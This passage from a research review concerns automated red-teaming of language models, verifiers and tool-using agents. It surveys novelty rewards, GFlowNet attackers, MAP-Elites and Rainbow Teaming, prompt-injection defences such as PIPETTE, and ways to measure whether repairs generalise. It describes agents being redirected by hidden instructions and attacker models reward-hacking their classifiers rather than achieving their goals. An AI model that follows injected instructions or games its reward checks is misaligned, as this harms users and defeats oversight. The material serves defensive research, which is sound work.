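A spillover near 1 suggests that the groups share a weakness, and one near 0 suggests that they don't. In Tamber and colleagues' reward-model results, training against gradient-chosen word swaps cut the success of those swaps by 28.3% and that of typing errors by 21.0%, so the spillover is $0.210/0.283$, or about 0.74. The two kinds of edit probably exploit much the same weakness. The same calculation would mean little for inserted sentences, because they rarely succeeded even before training. Researchers should also run the test in both directions, because fixing a broad weakness may also fix a narrow one, while fixing the narrow one may leave the broad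 one in place.

The most systematic tests of this kind involve ordinary classifiers and errors that no adversary caused. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) clustered the errors of two image classifiers and retrained each classifier on its original data plus 85% of the images in one cluster. Averaged over ten clusters, the retrained classifiers correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-back images in that cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on images, text and Android apps and found averages of 67–87% for the repaired cluster and 16–32% for the others. Spillover can be larger for text. In *GIST* (2023), repairing one cluster of a text classifier's errors also fixed 8% to 55% of the errors in other clusters.

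*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* suggests that the gains on other clusters come from related faults, but they could also come from retraining itself. The original classifier got all of these images wrong, so almost any retrained version would get some of them right. The gains also stayed between 27% and 31% whichever cluster the researchers repaired, which looks more like a general effect of retraining than like shared faults, although averaging over many clusters would also smooth out differences. Retraining on the original data alone would show how large this general effect is.

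### What if the verifier just becomes stricter?

For verifiers, the most serious confounder is strictness. A verifier that learns to reject more of everything will also reject more attacks from other groups, whether or not they share a weakness with the attacks it trained on. The control is to measure how much correct work it accepts. If the verifier gives scores, developers can then lower its passing mark until it accepts as much correct work as before, and measure the attacks again. With invented numbers:

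| | Before | After retraining on theorem attacks | Same verifier, passing mark lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Theorem attacks that succeed | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| Missing-case attacks that succeed | 50% | 25% | 48% |

The spillover is 0.55 without the control, which makes the two groups seem to share a weakness, but only 0.05 with it. The correct work needs to resemble the attacks, so it should include valid proofs by cases and theorems whose conditions hold. Otherwise the verifier might learn to distrust every proof by cases, and that distrust might barely show up in a general sample of correct work.

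*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* faced similar problems. A code change can stop a crash without fixing the bug, so the researchers added tools that detect memory errors even when the program keeps running. They also split one change that had fixed several bugs at once into five changes. Nobody can split a neural network's retraining so cleanly, because it changes many weights together. The repair test therefore gives evidence about how much two groups overlap, not a definite count of weaknesses.

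Testing a retrained verifier only by replaying old attacks can overstate the overlap between two groups of attacks. An attack tuned to one version of a verifier may fail against the next because of a small change, even though the underlying weakness remains. Searching again for attacks in the second group, with the same budget as the original search, would give a fairer result.

### PIPETTE: rewarding new strategies instead of new wording

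*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate of strategy diversity in the attacker's reward. It defends AI agents, not verifiers. These agents use tools such as email to carry out a user's task, and an attacker can hide instructions in the data the agents read. An attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

They first collected attacks with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two existing methods for training attackers by reinforcement learning. The attackers worked on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The team then retrained the agents on the successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the attack. They tested the retrained agents on 40 pairs from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack absent from training. The last two columns give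 the highest success rate among the three attacks. PIPETTE-Red is the team's own attacker.

| Agent and attacker | Training pairs broken | Attacks collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
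| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke more training pairs than RL-Hammer on both agents, but its attacks produced a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Each of the 40 test pairs accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four differences are only one or two pairs. Only the gap between 27.5% and 47.5% is large.

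He et al. suspect that both attackers kept applying a few strategies to new tasks. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding low word overlap and large embedding distance, but reported that the attacker could earn these rewards by changing letter case, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, but reduces this bonus once attacks begin to work. Neither method checks whether a new attack redirects the agent in a new way.

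#### The strategy dictionary

To get past the wording, He and colleagues compare explanations of the attacks. A small language model reads each successful attack and explains how each strategy in it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $X$. The method then looks for a dictionary $D$ of 32 vectors that can be combined to rebuild them:

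$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}, \qquad \lVert d_k \rVert_2 \le 1$$

$\Gamma$ records how much of each dictionary entry $d_k$ goes into each attack's explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second penalises the total weight on the entries, which favours explanations that use only a few. A language model then gives each entry a name and a description. One entry covers attacks that make the current task look finished and then reset the agent's instructions.

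For a new attack, the method finds the dictionary entries that best rebuild its explanation and shows the top five to another language model, which grades from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack. The Explainability Score (ES) is this grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It can differ from the share of the attack that the dictionary covers. Suppose an attack has one critical component, which counts double, and one minor component, and only the critical one matches an entry. The dictionary covers two-thirds of the weight, but the grade under the rules is 2, which becomes an ES of 0.25.

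The team used the score to estimate how well each attacker's discoveries covered an unseen kind of attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. Every 25 training steps, they built a new dictionary from all the attacker's successful attacks so far. With RL-Hammer's attacks, the average score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-8B. With PIPETTE-Red's, it reached about 0.60 and 0.77. PISmith's scores stagnated or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. The decline is odd because adding attacks to a collection can't remove the strategies already in it. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rarer ones when the dictionary is built. If so, the score partly reflects how often each strategy appears, not just whether the attacker has found it.

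#### The coverage reward and its results

PIPETTE-Red receives the usual reward for success plus, at half the weight, a coverage reward:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{ES})$$

The success reward is 1 or 0. A successful attack with an ES of 0.25 also earns a coverage reward of 0.75, while one that repeats a known strategy earns almost none. Failed attacks earn no coverage reward, so the attacker can't collect it by writing unusual nonsense. The team standardises each reward separately within a group of attacks before adding them, so that the success reward doesn't outweigh the coverage reward. They rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old explanations and adding only new ones that score below 0.5. The attacker could repeat one new strategy indefinitely if the dictionary never changed, or cycle back to old strategies if it held only recent attacks.

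PIPETTE-Red broke the most training pairs and produced the lowest worst-case success rate in all four settings. The most informative comparison is with PISmith on Qwen3-4B, where the two attackers broke almost the same share of pairs. But with reinforcement learning, the worst-case success rate was 20.0% for the defence trained on PIPETTE-Red and 47.5% for the one trained on PISmith. With fine-tuning, the rates were 2.5% and 12.5%.

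Greater strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. After fine-tuning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 58.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 49.5% and 53.6% for the other two collections. Llama-8B completed 29.9%, compared with 15.5% and 16.5%. Before fine-tuning, the agents completed 61.9% and 40.2%, so all three collections reduced task completion, but the varied attacks reduced it least. Collection size is harder to rule out as an explanation, since PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest for both agents. Training on equal numbers of attacks from each collection would be a cleaner test of variety.

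The complete system also trains the agent to check its data for instructions and to confirm that each planned action serves the user's task, and it adds a reward that gives credit to individual tokens. Against a genetic search with up to 248 attempts per pair, the attack success rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama-8B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. Completion of ordinary tasks changed by about one percentage point. These results combine the effects of better attacks and better training, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of variety than the table.

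### Do the strategies match the faults inside the system?

He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their grader against human judgements, and that low coverage of strategies may not be the only reason the other defences were weaker. It is also unclear whether each dictionary entry corresponds to a separate weakness. The team chose 32 entries after trying 16, 32 and 64, so the number is not an estimate of how many weaknesses the agent has. They could run the repair test on the dictionary by training the agent on attacks from one entry and measuring how often attacks from the other 31 succeed.

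Another approach is to group attacks by what happens inside the defended model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, recorded the internal activity of four chat models with and without each of 25 kinds of attack. The changes in activity clustered by kind, much as a person would sort the attacks by meaning. Even so, the results of their next experiment suggest that different kinds exploit a shared weakness. For each of the more effective kinds, the researchers averaged the change in activity and subtracted that average while the model processed other attacks that had previously succeeded. The success rate of those attacks fell from 100% to an average of 0–14%, depending on the model and on which kind's average was subtracted. When the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same size instead, the success rate was 57–71%.

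So attacks that form separate clusters inside a model can still depend on a shared mechanism. The comparison with a random vector shows that the effect isn't just noise, but the altered models may be refusing more requests of every kind, which is the strictness problem again. Testing for that would require measuring how often they refuse harmless requests.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found similar clusters in newer models in a much larger study, *MechAudit-40*. They sorted 40 kinds of attack into eight categories before looking at any internal activity. They then held out one kind at a time and tried to identify its category from how it changed the internal activity of five language models. They were right for 33 of the 40 (82.5%), when chance would rarely exceed 25%. Human categories therefore correspond to something inside the models. But they could identify 85% from rates of success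 and refusal alone, so the internal activity added nothing to the sorting. The changes also appeared when attacks failed, and Guo and colleagues say they did not locate a cause. The activity may mostly reflect what kind of text the model is reading.

Work closer to verifiers has so far drawn a coarser distinction, separating exploits from other responses without sorting the exploits by the weakness they use. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that when exploits and good answers got similarly high scores from a reward model, the model's internal activity made them easy to tell apart. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) clusters responses by the gradients they produce in a model into two groups, reward hacking and everything else. Nobody seems to have grouped attacks on a learned verifier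 by its internal activity, repaired the verifier against one group, and checked whether the grouping predicts which other attacks stop working.

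## How do novelty rewards and reward-proportional sampling keep one attacker varied?

Researchers have tried two changes to a single attacker's objective to keep it from repeating a few exploits. The first adds a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. The second trains the attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize reward. The best-known experiments with these methods date from 2024 and used chat models as targets, not verifiers.

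### A reward for differing from past attacks

In reinforcement learning for games and robots, "curiosity" means an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before release. With $y$ as an attack, their attacker maximises the average of

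$$R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \lambda_E\log\pi(y) + \lambda_1 B_1(y) + \lambda_2 B_2(y)$$

$R(y)$ is a classifier's estimate of how toxic the chat model's reply is. $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the attacker and its starting model write $y$, so the second term is the usual penalty for leaving the starting model. The third term rewards unpredictable writing. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the novelty rewards. $B_1$ is minus the attack's word overlap with earlier attacks, measured by Self-BLEU, and $B_2$ is minus its similarity in meaning, written here as an average:

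$$B_2(y) = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y' \in H}\cos\big(\phi(y), \phi(y')\big)$$

$H$ is the history of every attack so far, and $\phi$ is an embedding model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The attacker reads a short prompt, such as three ordinary instructions, and writes a fourth.
2. The chat model replies, and the classifier scores the reply.
3. The training program compares the attack with the history to compute its novelty.
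4. Reinforcement learning makes attacks with a high total reward more likely, and the new attack joins the history.

An attack therefore earns less each time the attacker repeats it. Suppose an attacker has exploited only weakness A of the four-weakness verifier. Another attack on A has an average similarity of 0.8 to its past attacks, and an attack on B has 0.2. With a weight of 1 on this similarity and no other terms, the attack on A earns $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$ and the attack on B earns $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so training favours B. This only works if the embedding model places attacks on A and B far apart, which it may not do.

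Hong and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters as the attacker. Against another GPT-2 that completed film reviews, the novelty rewards made the attacks more varied without making them less successful. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, the attacks were also more successful than those of plain reinforcement learning. The team suspects that exploring helped because successful attacks on these two models were harder to find.

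Simpler ways of adding variety worked less well. A larger penalty for diverging from its starting model made the attacker's attempts more varied but less successful. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes word choices more random, produced less variety than the novelty rewards did at 0.7. Rewarding the attacker for getting varied replies from the chat model didn't solve the problem either, because similar attacks could still get different replies.

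Hong and colleagues found 196 attacks that their classifier counted as successes against LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies and that had produced none on a standard test. But the four examples they print are odd rather than toxic. The classifier gave a 51% probability of toxicity to a reply that college football is not a real activity, and 85% to a reply that children can't do anything for their parents. At least some of the 196 attacks therefore seem to have exploited the classifier instead of the chat model.

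### How an attacker earns novelty cheaply

A novelty reward can encourage nonsense, because nonsense is very different from ordinary text. Hong and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for gibberish in their experiments with instruction-following models. Such a penalty doesn't stop an attacker from rewording a few strategies in fluent English, and He and colleagues found that this rewording was enough to earn the diversity rewards of later methods.

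The reward can also fade as the history grows. Suppose the history holds 1,000 attacks and the attacker finds an unusual one with an average similarity of 0.1 to them. If it then writes an exact copy, the copy's average similarity is

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.1 + 1}{1001} \approx 0.101$$

so the copy earns almost as much novelty as the original. Even with 100 copies in the history, the average is only 0.18. *DiveR-CT* shows that the change in reward from one near-copy to the next shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ attacks, and its remedy is to compare each attack only with its 16 nearest neighbours. Sixteen copies are then enough to bring the average similarity to 1.

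Choosing the weights for the novelty rewards is also difficult. Hong and colleagues used the same weights throughout, but warned that other models or tasks might need different ones, because a large novelty reward can outweigh the reward for success. This was still a problem in 2026. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term to one attacker's training, it became more varied and more successful on goals outside its training set, but slightly less successful on its training goals. When they added the term to their best set-up, which used a different target model and a longer training run, training collapsed for reasons they could not explain, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on its training goals.

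### Separating the goal of an attack from its style

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's embedding depends on its goal (what it asks for) and its strategy (how it asks), using 50 harmful goals, two lists of attack strategies and two embedding models. Pairs of attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the goal lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker that chooses its own goals can therefore earn more novelty reward by changing its goal than by finding a new strategy.

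At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the work into two steps. First, a language model produces a long list of varied goals, either from a few examples or from a dataset of past attacks. Each goal comes with a sample attack, which doesn't need to work, and a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target's reply achieves the goal. The team then trains an attacker to make several attempts at each goal. The attacker sees its previous attempts and whether they succeeded. Its reward for each attempt is

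$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and rewards staying close to the sample attack. Since the samples are varied, this helps keep attacks on different goals different from each other. $R_{\text{diversity}}$ applies to later attempts. Before normalisation, it equals 1 minus the similarity to the closest previous attempt at the same goal. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalises long attacks, because the attacker had learned to make its attempts look different by adding arbitrary text. Multiplying the terms prevents novelty from making up for failure.

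To compare style alone, the team uses the sample attacks to find the directions in the embedding space that represent goals. They then subtract the part of each attack that lies along those directions:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(y) = \phi(y) - P\,\phi(y)$$

$P$ is the projection onto the goal directions. Suppose an embedding has only four numbers, the first two for the goal and the last two for the style:

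| Attack | Goal | Style | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | story | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) |
| 2 | second | story | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| 3 | first | quiz | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) |

Attack 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with attack 2 and 0.64 with attack 3. A novelty reward based on the full embedding would therefore be higher for attack 2 as the follow-up to attack 1, although attack 2 only reuses the story. Removing the first two numbers from each embedding changes the similarities to 1 and 0, so the reward is now higher for attack 3, the quiz. Real embeddings won't separate this cleanly, and an attack in a new style may still exploit the same weakness.

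Beutel and colleagues tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model with safety training. They averaged each trained attacker's results over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between attacks, and used a general moderation classifier to determine which attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
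|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker with the style reward had more than twice the style diversity of the attacker with Hong and colleagues' rewards. The Hong-reward attacker was also unreliable, with a spread of 42 percentage points in success between runs, and Beutel and colleagues found that its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

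The success rates in the table are misleading because the attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier and ignore their assigned goals. When the researchers checked whether the replies achieved those goals, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for the two trained on several attempts. In tests that removed parts of the reward, keeping attacks close to the varied samples increased diversity more than the goal-specific questions did, but the researchers ran each version only once.

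Their other experiment avoided this problem. It used hidden instructions like those He and colleagues studied, and measured success only by the yes-or-no question. The attacker with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. Its style diversity was 0.62, against 0.56 for the attacker trained on single attempts and 0.50 for the one trained on several attempts without the style reward. These differences in diversity are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearer finding from the two experiments is that a varied list of goals helps little unless the attacker's reward depends on achieving them, and that probably applies to verifiers too.

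### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a model that builds something step by step, in this case an attack one token at a time, and learns to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{R(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} R(y')$$

If two attacks succeed 60% and 50% of the time and these rates are their rewards, the odds between them are

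$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{0.6/Z}{0.5/Z} = 1.2$$

or 1.2 to 1. With the same two numbers, ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 0.005 had an optimum of about 485 million to 1. If the four-weakness verifier had exactly one possible attack per weakness, $Z$ would be 1.9. The attacker would exploit A 47% of the time, B 32%, C 16% and D 5%, so the developers would soon see all four.

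Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so the attacker learns an estimate of $Z$ during training. The usual training objective, called the trajectory balance loss, is

$$L(y) = \big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

The loss is zero for every attack only when $\pi(y) = R(y)/Z$. Suppose the two attacks from the example are the only ones possible, the estimate of $Z$ is correct at 1.1, and the attacker writes the first 90% of the time. The losses are

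$$\left(\log\frac{1.1 \times 0.9}{0.6}\right)^2 = 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\log\frac{1.1 \times 0.1}{0.5}\right)^2 = 2.29$$

To reduce them, training has to make the first attack rarer, even though it is more successful. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make it more common.

However, the attacker samples individual texts in proportion to their reward, so how often it exploits a weakness also depends on how many texts work against it. If A has 10 working attacks and B has 1,000, their total rewards are 9 and 600, and the attacker exploits A only about 1.5% of the time. Even with perfect sampling, the attacker could rarely exploit a serious weakness if few texts work against it.

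### Two training stages

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a GFlowNet to attack chat models. Their reward is roughly

$$R(y) = s(y)^{1/\beta} \times \pi_0(y)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(y)$ is the toxicity score of the reply, averaged on a logarithmic scale over several replies. The second factor favours natural text, since $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model would write the attack. The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply each factor separates good attacks from bad ones.

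With this reward, the odds of sampling an attack that scores 0.6 rather than an equally natural one that scores 0.5 depend on $\beta$. The odds are 1.2 to 1 if $\beta$ is 1, $1.2^{10}$ (about 6) to 1 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and $1.2^{100}$ (about 83 million) to 1 if $\beta$ is 0.01. Lee and colleagues tried all three values. Sampling in proportion to reward can therefore concentrate on the best attacks about as strongly as maximising the reward with a small penalty. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Attacks* that the two targets have the same mathematical form.

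Any advantage in variety must then come mainly from how the GFlowNet learns. Its loss is valid for attacks from any source, so the attacker can train on old attacks as well as new ones. Lee and colleagues drew about half of the training attacks from a store of earlier ones and sampled the rest from the current attacker, often with altered randomness. A successful attack can therefore keep influencing training after the attacker has stopped generating it.

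The first stage was hard to tune. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical attacks that had nearly equal toxicity rewards but log naturalness rewards of −83, −88 and −26. The third was much shorter, and long texts have low probabilities because they contain more words. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would write the third attack more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others. Lowering $\beta$ puts more weight on toxicity, but the attacker may find strange text that fools the classifier. Lowering $\gamma$ too far makes the attacker write natural but harmless requests.

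To solve this, they added a second stage. They collected every attack from the first stage that passed a minimum standard for toxicity and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. Each attack that passed counted equally, so small differences in reward no longer mattered. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first. Across the values of $\beta$ they tried, the GFlowNet alone produced attacks that were either successful or varied, while adding the second stage made them reasonably good on both measures.

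### Transfer to other models and safety tuning

Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, and then tried 1,024 attacks from each on ten other models.

| Attacker | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on the ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% on all ten |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
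| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

Plain reinforcement learning produced nearly identical attacks that rarely worked on other models. The two-stage attacks transferred much better, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses. In a separate test, 65% of the attacks from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Rescoring the stored attacks against a new target and repeating only the second stage, which takes little compute, produced a better attacker than transferring the original one unchanged.

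The attacker with novelty rewards failed completely on Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, even though its attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat were more varied than those of the two-stage attacker (an average cosine distance of 0.85 against 0.68). It probably failed because Hong and colleagues add novelty to the reward for success. If every attack fails, the rewards differ almost only by novelty, so the attacker learns only to vary its attacks. Hong and colleagues reported 196 successes on Llama-2-7b-chat. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier, so the failure on that model somewhat supports the suspicion that many of the 196 were classifier errors, although the set-ups differed in other ways.

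Like He and colleagues, Song and colleagues reward novelty only in attacks that work. That avoids this failure but doesn't help the attacker find its first successful attack.

For each attack method, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it on 1,024 of the method's attacks, paired with refusals. They then tested every copy against every attacker. The copy trained on the two-stage attacks was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods. None of the other copies could withstand the two-stage attacks. The fine-tuned model's scores on six general benchmarks barely changed.

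This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Only the two-stage attacks were both effective and varied. The 1,024 attacks from plain reinforcement learning were nearly identical, and those from the attacker with novelty rewards didn't work even before the repair. The attackers were also trained before the repair, so the test doesn't show how well the repaired model would resist an attacker trained against it. Benchmarks of general ability can also easily miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

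### Attacks that the sampler never writes

A GFlowNet can have zero loss on everything it writes and still miss the worst weaknesses. Suppose that an attacker has only ever exploited C and D of the four-weakness verifier, again with one attack per weakness. It estimates $Z$ as $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$ and writes the attack on C 75% of the time and the one on D 25%. Then

$$\log 0.4 + \log 0.75 - \log 0.3 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log 0.4 + \log 0.25 - \log 0.1 = 0$$

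so nothing in the loss pushes it towards A or B. Replaying old attacks doesn't help, because the store contains no attacks on A or B either. More random sampling might eventually find one, but that depends on luck and on what the starting model tends to write. *DiveR-CT* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and points to the 3,003 hand-collected toxic prompts that Lee and colleagues used. A novelty reward at least gives the attacker a reason to leave familiar territory, even if it often leaves in a useless direction.

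Later work has changed both the loss and the target. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the instability of GFlowNets to bad estimates of $Z$, and compares attacks in pairs so that $Z$ cancels out. This makes training steadier, but it still compares only attacks that the attacker has written.

Yun and colleagues instead change the chat model during training. They found that both novelty rewards and GFlowNets still tended to settle on attacks that were easy to find. The three GFlowNet attacks they print as examples are all attempts to get private information about someone. They regularly train the chat model to refuse the attacks found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them, and then restart the attacker from its original weights.

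They also compared the methods as sources of training data for repair, using four small chat models. Before repair, the models resisted an average of 39.6% of attacks from a range of methods. Training on attacks from plain reinforcement learning raised this to 81.5%. With novelty rewards added, it reached 82.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. GFlowNet attacks raised it to 91.0%, and attacks from a GFlowNet facing a regularly repaired model raised it to 99.7%.

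## How does quality-diversity search collect different attacks?

In quality-diversity search, researchers decide in advance which kinds of attack they want, and the search keeps the strongest attack it has found of each kind, even if it is weak compared with attacks of other kinds. Novelty rewards and GFlowNets instead leave the attacker to discover which kinds exist. Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to stored solutions and keeps the changes that help. Its early tests used simulated robots and small neural networks, not language models.

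### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it. They showed this with a simulated robot in a maze that has dead ends close to the exit. If robots are scored on how near the exit they finish, the search keeps selecting ones that drive into the dead ends, because the real route first leads away from the exit.

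Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit. It scores each robot by the average distance from its final position $x$ to the $k$ nearest positions $\mu_i$ that other robots have reached:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Novelty search keeps an archive of positions that were unusual when a robot first reached them, so robots get little reward for returning to them. In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, it produced a robot that found the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked in 3 of 40 runs, about as often as selecting robots at random (4 of 40).

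Lehman and Stanley attribute the difference to stepping stones, which are solutions that look poor but are a small change away from something better. A robot that stops far from the exit may need only a small change to get past the dead end, and novelty search keeps it because it is unusual.

Novelty search works badly when there are endless ways to be different. After Lehman and Stanley removed two of a maze's outer walls, robots could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the ordinary reward. Similarly, some attackers earned novelty by adding arbitrary text to their attacks.

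Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, brought performance back in without making all solutions compete with each other. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of performance and a few descriptors, which are features that should vary. Divide each descriptor into categories or ranges. Their combinations form the cells of a grid, called the archive.
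2. Generate some random solutions, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors.
3. Pick a stored solution at random and make a changed copy of it, called a mutation.
4. Score the copy and measure its descriptors to find its cell.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or holds a weaker solution. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the time or computing budget runs out.

Mouret and Clune describe their results, which come from an early draft, as preliminary. In their neural network experiment, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm even at finding the single best network. In an experiment with simulated soft robots, it filled far more cells than the conventional algorithm, but its robots were further from the best known for their cells. Both algorithms tested the same number of robots, but MAP-Elites spread its tests over many more cells.

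### A small archive of attacks on a verifier

For example, the four-weakness verifier lets through misapplied theorems (A, 0.9), missing cases (B, 0.6), unit errors (C, 0.3) and rounding errors (D, 0.1). Suppose the attacker edits correct solutions. Two descriptors, whether an edit changes a calculation or an argument and whether it changes one line or several, give a 2×2 grid of attacks. An attack's score is how much it raises the verifier's score for wrong work.

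| Attack | Made from | What the edit does | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random start | converts a unit wrongly | calculation, one line | 0.3 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | random start | carries a rounding error forward | calculation, several lines | 0.1 | fills an empty cell |
| 3 | attack 1 | repeats the wrong conversion in later lines | calculation, several lines | 0.3 | replaces attack 2 |
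| 4 | attack 3 | uses a theorem that doesn't apply and defends it at length | argument, several lines | 0.2 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | attack 4 | cites the theorem and drops the defence | argument, one line | 0.9 | fills an empty cell |
| 6 | attack 5 | uses the theorem again in later lines | argument, several lines | 0.9 | replaces attack 4 |

Attack 4 is a stepping stone to attack 5. Its long false defence reveals the error, so it scores lower than the attack it came from. A search that kept only the strongest attack would have discarded it and might never have reached attack 5.

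Every cell now holds an attack, but these attacks exploit only A and C. Attack 3 replaced the only attack on D. An attack on B can't enter the archive, because it would belong in one of the two argument cells, where attacks on A already score 0.9. If the developers perfectly repaired the weaknesses that the archived attacks exploit, the worst case would be 0.6, which is no better than with an attacker that found only A. If the type of error had been a descriptor, with one category for each of the four types, the archive could have kept attacks on all four.

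### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) adapted MAP-Elites to attack chat models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their archive is a 10×10 grid. One descriptor is the risk category, such as fraud or violence, and the other is the attack style, such as role play or misspelling. Language models do most of the work in each iteration:

1. The program picks a stored attack at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
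2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style.
3. A filter discards the rewrite if it shares too many words and phrases with the original.
4. The chat model under attack replies, and a judge model compares this reply with its reply to the attack already in the cell. The attack that drew the more harmful reply gets the cell.

The judge compares replies instead of scoring them because a search can learn to exploit a scoring model. An attack might also reach the top of a fixed scale, and no better attack could then score higher.

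After 2,000 iterations of the search, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the stored attacks as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did not use GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 81% of a sample, and the raters agreed with each other on 83%.

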